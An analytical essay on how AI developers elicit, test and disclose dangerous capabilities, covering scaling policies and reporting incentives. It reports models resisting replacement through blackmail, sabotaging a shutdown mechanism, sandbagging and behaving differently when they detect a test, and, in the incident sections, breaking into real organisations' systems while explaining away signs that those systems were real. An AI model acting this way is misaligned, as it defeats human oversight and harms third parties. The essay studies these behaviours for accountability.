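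The comparison has limits. The three developers published their reports before STREAM existed, and the three researchers had worked on the standard together. The researchers also chose some of the most detailed reports, so other companies would probably have done worse. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### What the reports of late 2026 disclose

Developers now disclose more about the reasoning effort used in their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) shows how performance changes with the amount of reasoning the model does, instead of giving a single score. In an August update, OpenAI said that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. It runs tests of everyday safety, such as how the model handles mental health, at the lowest setting it offers, because most people use the model that way.

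OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the tests that OpenAI used to judge each capability threshold from those it included only for information, so readers can see which results counted. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for hacking and was the first model it had released that met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of OpenAI, gives the company credit for admitting this.

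The same card shows how test conditions can favour a reassuring result. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without guardrails, and they judged it weak at this. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge. The result is therefore evidence about amateurs, but a skilled adversary might get more from the model. OpenAI withheld the detailed findings as too hazardous to publish. For another test, in which the model ran a simulated laboratory, OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning.

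Anthropic's recent reports explain more of the company's reasoning than its 2025 reports did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explained that the newer model still had several of the weaknesses that had led to this conclusion about Mythos 5.1. It also reported how a "helpful-only" version, with reduced safety training, performed on a test of running covert influence campaigns.

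In November, Anthropic reported an exercise in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic disclosed that the teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so better tools might have produced higher scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model was below the threshold but complains that readers cannot tell what number would have crossed it. Reed and colleagues had found that every report in 2025 omitted this information, among other items.

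### Why the gaps exist

Fear of bad publicity could explain why Google DeepMind left out expert scores, which would have made its model look more dangerous. But its report was also the only one of the three to give confidence intervals for the virology test, and OpenAI and Anthropic published expert scores that their models beat. Developers also left out harmless facts, such as the number of questions in a test, and haste or inattention could explain those omissions more easily than fear of publicity.

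Cost is also a poor explanation for why reports omit details such as the number of questions or an expert score, because anyone can copy these from the paper that introduced the test. It better explains why developers did not, for example, run ten attempts on long research tasks or hire a large team to imitate attackers.

The need for secrecy explains why developers publish few questions about biological weapons, but not why they omit the number of attempts or the version of the model, since those details would help no one build a weapon. Reed and colleagues suggest that some details of elicitation could help attackers or be commercially valuable. They recommend that developers show the full details to an independent party, who could then publicly confirm that the testing was sound. A developer worried only about hazards should welcome this, but one hiding weak testing would have a reason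 to refuse.

Immature methods probably account for a good part of the problem. METR had no model to sell and still could not get a usable number for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier Lag* reports that researchers typically make claims about a model's ability without describing how they elicited it, even though few of them would lose anything by reporting a high score.

The most useful evidence would come from comparing tests within a single model report. A developer prepares its coding results and its weapons results for the same release date, with the same staff and budget. Haste or immature methods should therefore weaken elicitation in both, whereas a developer avoiding bad news should give the model more attempts and better tools on the coding tests than on the weapons tests. Hacking tests would be a useful intermediate case, because a high score is bad news but also attracts customers. Researchers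 can rarely make this comparison, because developers seldom publish how much effort went into each test.

Comparing public and confidential results could separate the effect of publicity from the effect of a developer's fear of crossing its own capability thresholds, which would trigger burdensome requirements. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results much affected what companies did with their models. If that is right, the thresholds would give developers little motive to understate capabilities.

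### Sandbagging by developers and by models

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and a low score cannot show that the underperformance was deliberate. A developer might sandbag to avoid bad press or expensive safeguards. A model might do so because it has learned that alarming results lead to restrictions or retraining. In that case the model is deceiving the developer too, so the developer has the same interest as an outside tester in finding out.

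There is no public evidence that any major developer has deliberately made a model fail a dangerous-capability evaluation. Stein-Perlman made the less serious charge that companies do too little to elicit their models' abilities and explain too little. A developer could also make a model underperform by accident, without noticing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only suppress it, so that it comes back later.

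Evidence about models is more worrying but indirect. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little information about how the model's behaviour changed. These were tests of conduct, so they do not show that the model hid any ability. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists the possibility as a limitation.

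An unexpected drop in scores is another possible sign. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests and wondered whether it was sandbagging. SecureBio also found lower scores on two of its knowledge tests, and the railfree version scored 69.8% on the DNA screening test, against 72.8% for the previous model. These results make careless testing by OpenAI a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out sandbagging, because a model that underperforms for its developer could do the same for SecureBio. However, small declines between versions are common for ordinary reasons, and SecureBio found gains on other tests.

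Redwood Research argues that a sandbagging model faces a dilemma. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, those results will look odd beside its other abilities. If it underperforms on many, engineers trying to improve the model will probably train the behaviour away. The argument is weaker for unusual abilities, such as evading a monitoring system, because nobody knows how well a model should perform at them.

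Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a contest to find out how well testers can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. Another team had to identify them, with 160 hours of work in the first round. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging. In a second round of 80 hours, the team could also train the models. It caught the sandbagging model it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average.

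The testers were better at restoring hidden abilities than at proving that a model was sandbagging. Training on a single correct example from the test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. A developer that only wants to know how dangerous a model might be can still train every model this way and use the higher score.

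Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance planted by researchers may be easier to remove than the kind a model develops on its own. They used only ten models, including those in a practice round, and their tests had clear right answers, unlike much dangerous work. Outside testers also need permission to train a model before they can use this method, and many can only send it questions.

### An AI counterpart to risk adjustment

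New York compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients. A capability test could similarly use a well-studied older model to measure how much ability the test setup brings out. In the RE-Bench example, METR got 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while Anthropic's setup got 0.21, or 41% of that. If Anthropic's setup held back Sonnet 3.7 by the same proportion, dividing that model's score of 0.24 by 0.41 would give an adjusted score of about 0.58. This is a crude estimate, given Anthropic's warning about comparing the scores, but readers would have learned much more from it than from 0.24.

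A developer could defeat this adjustment by working harder to elicit the older model's capabilities than the new one's, which would make the setup appear to need no correction. Even an honest comparison could underestimate the new model's capabilities, because the new model may be able to use tools that the older one could not.

Developers could instead publish how scores change with effort, as OpenAI has begun to do with reasoning. If a report shows success rates of 10%, 19% and 27% for one, two and three attempts, readers can see that the rate is still rising and that 27% is not a ceiling. A developer could game this by stopping the measurements early, or by adding effort that does not help, such as reasoning time for a model that lacks an essential tool. It could also exaggerate its effort, much as hospitals can record patients as sicker than they are. OpenAI reports that it used more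 than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, but that figure does not measure how good the search was.

A fixed minimum would be simpler to check. It might require developers to test a version of the model without safeguards, give it the tools an attacker would have, allow at least ten attempts and train it somewhat on similar tasks in every dangerous-capability evaluation. One of the company policies graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* already commits to using prompts, extra training and tools, but only in the in-depth tests that the company runs if preliminary ones cannot rule out a dangerous ability. A weak preliminary test could therefore mean that the in-depth tests are never run. Developers could also meet a minimum with poor prompts and superficial training, and would have little reason to exceed it.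 Regulators would need to revise the minimum often as elicitation methods improved. Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests for the same reason.

Disclosure is the less controversial part of a minimum standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that reports on biological safety tests name the models tested and describe the methods and any human participants.

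The most direct check is to have a second team try to beat the developer's score. Its members could earn a bonus for every point they add, which would give them a reason to raise the score even if the developer wants it low. If a capable team with good access adds little, readers can trust the original result more, without relying on the developer's account of how hard it tried.

How much the second team can check depends largely on what the developer lets it do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard levels of access to the model, to information about it and to testing time, and some laws may require such access. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. Anthropic could edit METR's first draft of the summary,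 but METR approved the final text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. They let METR report the record rate of cheating, so developers with the right to approve a text do not always remove bad news.

A developer can also choose a friendly team, and a team that wants to be invited back may not test the model too hard. SecureBio tries to limit this by following a published standard for independent testers and by releasing some reports separately from the developer. Paying for each added point instead tempts a team to overstate the model's abilities, because it could train the model on the test's answers and claim to have uncovered a hidden ability. Keeping some questions from both teams until the end would prevent that.

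*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes marking each score when only the developer has published a result for that test. But a developer could have the mark removed by paying an outside group to repeat the test with the same tools and number of attempts. This would reproduce a low score without showing whether the model could do better.

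## Anthropic's capability thresholds: when a test result carries a penalty

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an implied promise to stop developing AI models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the change, said the promise had put enormous pressure on the company to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. His account is first-hand, unlike most evidence about developers' motives, but he was defending the change.

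### How the thresholds worked

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to adopt such a policy, and 11 others have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organization GovAI.

The policy set capability thresholds and required Anthropic to have a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), ready before a model reached each one. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly for models that could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 combined filters that block dangerous questions and answers with stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it expected to need them only for models several generations away.

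Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay release if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to the text Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. From 2024, however, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

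The first version also had detailed rules for testing, including tests every three months and a set share of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of these rules with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as giving the model several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them.

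### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began arguing for a rewrite the following month. He was mainly concerned about two thresholds that no model had yet reached. One was being able to give substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources, and the other was being able to dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such abilities within two years.

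Staff generally understood that the next safeguards would include protecting models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in two years without a pause, possibly a long one, or restrictions heavy enough to have much the same effect. He also thought a pause by one company would do the public little good. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore badly damage Anthropic for no clear benefit.

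Karnofsky wrote that this subjected the company's risk assessments to "distortive pressures". He felt pressure to declare both that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Even a perfect capability test would not reveal distortion in the claims about safeguards. He added that he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

The admission is somewhat embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes it more believable. But it also helps Karnofsky's case, because if the thresholds distorted the company's judgment, dropping the pause looks like a safety improvement. He also said that the company made no unreasonable calls, but he was advising on the policy at the time. He gave no example of a test or rating that the pressure affected, so outsiders can't check either claim. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, also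 said that the original approach distorted incentives and judgment, but Thomas was defending the same change.

A company under strong pressure can still make a reasonable decision when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without better safeguards would do 100 units of harm, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. If adopting them means a loss of 10 units, a company weighing the two should do so once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If the only adequate response is a pause that means a loss of 80 units, the company will pause only once it thinks the chance exceeds 80%. If tests suggest a 40% chance, it would adopt the safeguards in the first case but would not pause in the second. Either decision could be defended. But if the company announces only that the model is below the threshold, readers will not learn that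 the tests suggested a 40% chance of danger.

### The pause and publication

The pressure Karnofsky describes came mainly from the pause, so confidential reporting would not have removed it. Publicity mattered indirectly. No law enforced the pause, and Anthropic could rewrite its policy, so the main deterrent to ignoring a threshold would have been public anger at a broken promise. The case therefore shows how attaching a consequence to a finding can affect a developer's judgment, but it shows little about what happens when a published result has no such consequence.

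### Stronger safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that any model had crossed the threshold for them. Its models could pass most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies could finish.

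This decision is the best evidence that Anthropic did not always look for the reassuring answer. The company could have waited for proof, but it took on the work of building the filters into its products, keeping them up to date, and dealing with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked.

But the company could bear these costs, and it later described them as reasonable. The required safeguards were also feasible, so the decision did not lead to a pause. Karnofsky was worried about much more expensive findings. A company might well be cautious when it would lose some money and customers, but not when it would have to stop work for years.

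Anthropic also narrowed one of the requirements that month. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that many people getting around the filters posed a greater danger than one employee stealing the model. That may be correct, but the revision also shows a second way to reduce the penalty for a finding, which is to change what the finding requires.

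Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. The company ruled that the model had not reached the threshold of being able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. But it said on its policy page that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Had the model reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for its most capable models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly. Because Anthropic did much of the required work regardless, it had little to gain from wrongly ruling that the model was below the threshold.

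### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 two weeks later, on February 24. Anthropic mainly argued that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers could set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also thought that one company might not be able to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone.

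The table compares what the main findings required before and after the change:

| What a model can do | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Help better-resourced teams or state programmes make more dangerous weapons | Stricter safeguards, mostly undefined, or a pause | Safeguards as strong as ASL-3 on more uses, and recommendations to policymakers |
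| Do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | A written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals | No longer a threshold |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | Stricter safeguards, mostly undefined, or a pause | Work on published safety goals, a report on the risks and, in some cases, outside review or a delay |

The stricter safeguards remain, but as recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic still says it will delay a model that dramatically speeds up research if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs.

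Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company is going ahead. Model reports usually accompany a release, but Risk Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already assessed.

A second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. By April, Anthropic had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for those projects. A company that sets and grades its own goals has a reason to choose easy ones, and starting a project is easier than achieving a given level of security.

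The new policy also provides for outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms. Review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. Karnofsky said the requirement was narrow because such reviews were untested and Anthropic would have little recourse against an unfair reviewer, since it could not discuss sensitive details in public.

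### Reports without the threat of a pause

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest in a Risk Report if an unwelcome conclusion did not trigger an unreasonable penalty. Under the old policy, the company had to show that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough. Now it can say that a risk is high and explain why it is proceeding anyway.

The first Risk Report, from February 2026, offers little support for this. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, where Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. Anthropic based this conclusion partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could add to the danger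 by greatly speeding up research well before it fully automated the work.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), updated to account for planned corrections, still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The miscounted answer may have been a simple mistake, but it and the weak survey show that removing the pause did not by itself produce a careful assessment. The outside review did more to expose these problems.

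Anthropic disclosed more in its second report, published on August 14. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one of the report's most embarrassing disclosures, an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is, and it now corrected its February rating. That rating was too favourable because the company did not know about the problem, and a reporting system that rewards candour cannot prevent such errors.

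Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also reported that AI agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which could teach models to hide their reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) said that his initial scepticism about these reports had been wrong and that Anthropic had revealed alarming information it did not have to disclose. He added that his favourable view assumed the company was not leaving out the worst.

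Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Webull, the company said its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but that it chose the more cautious rating because of uncertainty. This fits Karnofsky's prediction, since a cautious rating no longer brings a pause closer. For the same reason, Anthropic gave up less with this decision than with the one in May 2025. Publishing a "high" rating would be a much harder test of the company's honesty, and Anthropic has not yet done so.

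Anthropic had also been fairly open before it dropped the pause. In 2024 it admitted the gaps in its elicitation. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the risk of harmful autonomous actions by the company's models, and Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside it. The company did this as practice, before its policy required it. Growing experience, or the number of things that had gone wrong, may therefore explain the detail in the August report as much as the end of the pause does.

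### What the change gave up

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favorably as they studied it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to keep a promise to pause, and preferred that it state its limits honestly. They pointed out that if Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little to the danger, even if they added a lot. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially the information about internal models.

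Williams and Freund still had serious concerns. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic believed the danger was real, and might have moved governments or other companies to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not have the same effect. They also worried that other developers could copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports, and that Anthropic would, for now, set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to remove from the public reports.

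Chris Painter of METR feared that without a clear line that could halt development, danger might increase gradually without setting off an alarm. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic would invest less in precautions if it never had to stop. By the same reasoning, a company that does not have to act on a bad result has less reason to pay for the thorough tests that might produce one, and it can meet a duty to publish with a long report based on weak evidence.

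Karnofsky replies that embarrassment and pressure from managers still give staff a reason to do the work. He accepts that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report, and hopes that outsiders will compare reports from different companies. But he credits the old policy with making Anthropic's filters much harder to evade than they would have been otherwise, because it made them a requirement for departments across the company. On his evidence, a demanding but achievable requirement improved safety, and the problems came from requirements that the company could not meet without stopping. This supports choosing consequences a developer can bear more than removing consequences altogether.

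### Thresholds that moved after the pause was gone

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) counted AI progress as dramatically faster if its rate was double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) added that the rate must be double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research.

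The difference between the April and July versions could be large. Anthropic measures progress partly by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. Suppose the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was a ninefold scaleup per year, and that progress without AI would now have slowed to threefold. If AI keeps the rate at ninefold, researchers make two years' progress in one, because 3 × 3 = 9. That meets the April version's test for a doubled rate. The July version would require an 81-fold scaleup per year (9 × 9).

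Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress might continue without accelerating. This is a reasonable argument about what the threshold should measure, but the revision also makes the threshold harder to cross. Because crossing it can still lead to compulsory outside review or a delay, Anthropic still has some incentive to avoid the finding, though a much weaker one than the threat of a pause.

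In May, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, with mixed effects. The April version covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one includes damage comparable to COVID-19, but only if the model can replace the rare experts such a project would otherwise need. Mowshowitz worries that this overlooks other ways a model could help. He accepts that developers sometimes have good reasons to loosen their rules, but wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. He argues that a company in a hurry to release a model will tend to find reasons to dismiss the crossing.

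## Claude's blackmail test and the 2026 hacking incidents: what happens after bad news is published

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but many headlines about the release focused on a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic had designed and run the test and published the result itself. Some observers worried that the reaction would lead other developers to withhold similar results.

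### The test

Anthropic told Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It also gave the model access to company emails, which implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, according to the part of the model report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude 4 You*.

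Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When Opus 4 had other options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them. The 84% figure therefore comes from a scenario designed to produce bad behaviour and is not an estimate of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. Earlier Claude models had also attempted blackmail, though less often.

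The same report described how Opus 4 sometimes acted against users who seemed to be doing something seriously wrong. If it was given command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative", it might lock them out of a system or email the press and the police. Anthropic presented this as a concern and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

### The reaction

Goldman (2025), a journalist at Fortune, reports in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that headlines said the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". On social media, people attacked Anthropic over the model's "ratting behavior", and some said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought other companies would probably disclose less to avoid a similar backlash.

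Mowshowitz complained that critics were presenting rare behaviours as common, and as something Anthropic had built in and endorsed. He quoted David Manheim, who compared Anthropic to the only car company to publish how many people its cars killed or injured. That company would look extremely unsafe, but it would also have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

Manheim's comparison understates the problem in one respect. A New York hospital could not improve its death rate by searching less, because deaths are hard to overlook, but a developer has to search for bad behaviour before it can count it. Suppose two developers' models each misbehave in one scenario in 200. A developer that tries 1,000 scenarios can expect to find five cases, while one that tries 20 has a 90% chance of finding none. If both publish everything they find, the developer that searched harder will look worse.

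### The same test on 16 models

The following month, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In the main version, the researchers instructed each model to serve American interests. The model then learned from emails that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day with a system that had the opposite goals. A second version kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model:

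| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate with replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail rate with replacement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | about 0% |
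| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% | about 0% |

Claude was not the only model that attempted blackmail. No model did so in a control version with neither a threat nor a goal conflict, so the pressure in the scenario seems to have caused the behaviour.

The table doesn't reliably show which developer has the safest model. Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted the scenarios to make two of its own models, Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.6, misbehave more often. It had not done this for the other models, whose rates might have been higher in scenarios designed around them. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from zero to 12% after a small addition to the prompt. The eight-point gap between Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last column could easily be due to chance.

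The rates could also overstate or understate the danger. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This suggests that artificial tests may understate the problem, but a model's stated beliefs may not match what drives its behaviour. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

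Anthropic benefited from showing that its competitors' models did the same thing, but it released its code so others could check the results. Outsiders had also begun finding similar behaviour on their own. Goldman reports that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had found OpenAI's o3 sabotaging a mechanism meant to shut it down, even though it had been explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Staying silent about how a released model behaves therefore gives a developer limited protection, because anyone with access can test the model. Staying silent about weapons tests protects a developer more, because outsiders usually need its permission to test a model without safeguards.

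### Who disclosed the break-ins first

The victims in the blackmail test were fictional, but in July 2026 developers began to report that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Some of those organisations had their own evidence of the break-ins.

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not name the models responsible. OpenAI (2026) identified them on July 21 as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face. OpenAI said that its security team had noticed the activity, but Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack when the two companies made contact. Keeping quiet would have been risky for OpenAI, so its disclosure is weak evidence that it shares bad news voluntarily.

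OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but the title of its announcement described the two companies as partners addressing a "security incident during model evaluation". The announcement also served as advertising, because in it OpenAI argued that security teams needed models with advanced hacking skills and invited them to apply for access to its own.

The first announcement left many questions unanswered. Two days later, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident and said the investigation was continuing, Fortune (2026) reported. Security researchers and executives pressed the company to share more, and the details came out gradually. On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that its models had also got into a small number of accounts on other services. The next day it said that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their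 findings. OpenAI later published a full technical report.

Anthropic had less reason than OpenAI to expect exposure. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to begin searching its records on July 23. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed. Leaving aside any legal duty to report, Anthropic could probably have told the victims privately and published nothing, so its report is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's announcement.

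However, the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic did not find any of them until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Publishing bad news can therefore help other companies find their own problems. The publishing company does not receive that benefit, so companies that consider only their own interests will tend to publish too little.

On August 4 the AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The outside tester published first, and Anthropic's assessment followed in October, on the same day as a further report by the institute.

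The reported rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are 0.004%, while the institute's nine out of 43 are 21%, roughly 5,000 times as high. Anthropic's figure covers many different tests and several models, whereas the institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and the two may not have counted the same kinds of action. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour, but a company choosing one for a headline would prefer the lower one.

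Meta said on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company and blamed an error by a testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a brief statement, Meta called the incident similar to "previously reported instances with other companies". CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* noted that this was the third such case in recent weeks. By then Meta could present its incident as part of an industry-wide problem, which OpenAI could not do in July. Google confirmed its own case in September, which The Indian Express reported under the headline "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI".

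### A first account that was too favourable

Anthropic gave a detailed account in July but interpreted the facts in its own favour. It contrasted the incidents with OpenAI's and described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, which was untrue because of a misconfiguration, and it thought they had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that its most recent model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

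By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents partly to faults in the models. On September 9, Anthropic explicitly withdrew its July interpretation. It now thought that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to complete a task. The model that stopped may have done so by chance, since it usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it from points in the same run.

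Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. The company said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and explained that it had been trying to disclose quickly.

That explanation is plausible, since Anthropic published within a week of starting its review. But the mistakes in interpretation all favoured the company, and haste alone should produce some in the other direction. Readers of a quick disclosure should probably trust its account of what happened more than its account of why. Waiting six weeks for a better explanation would have left other developers without a warning.

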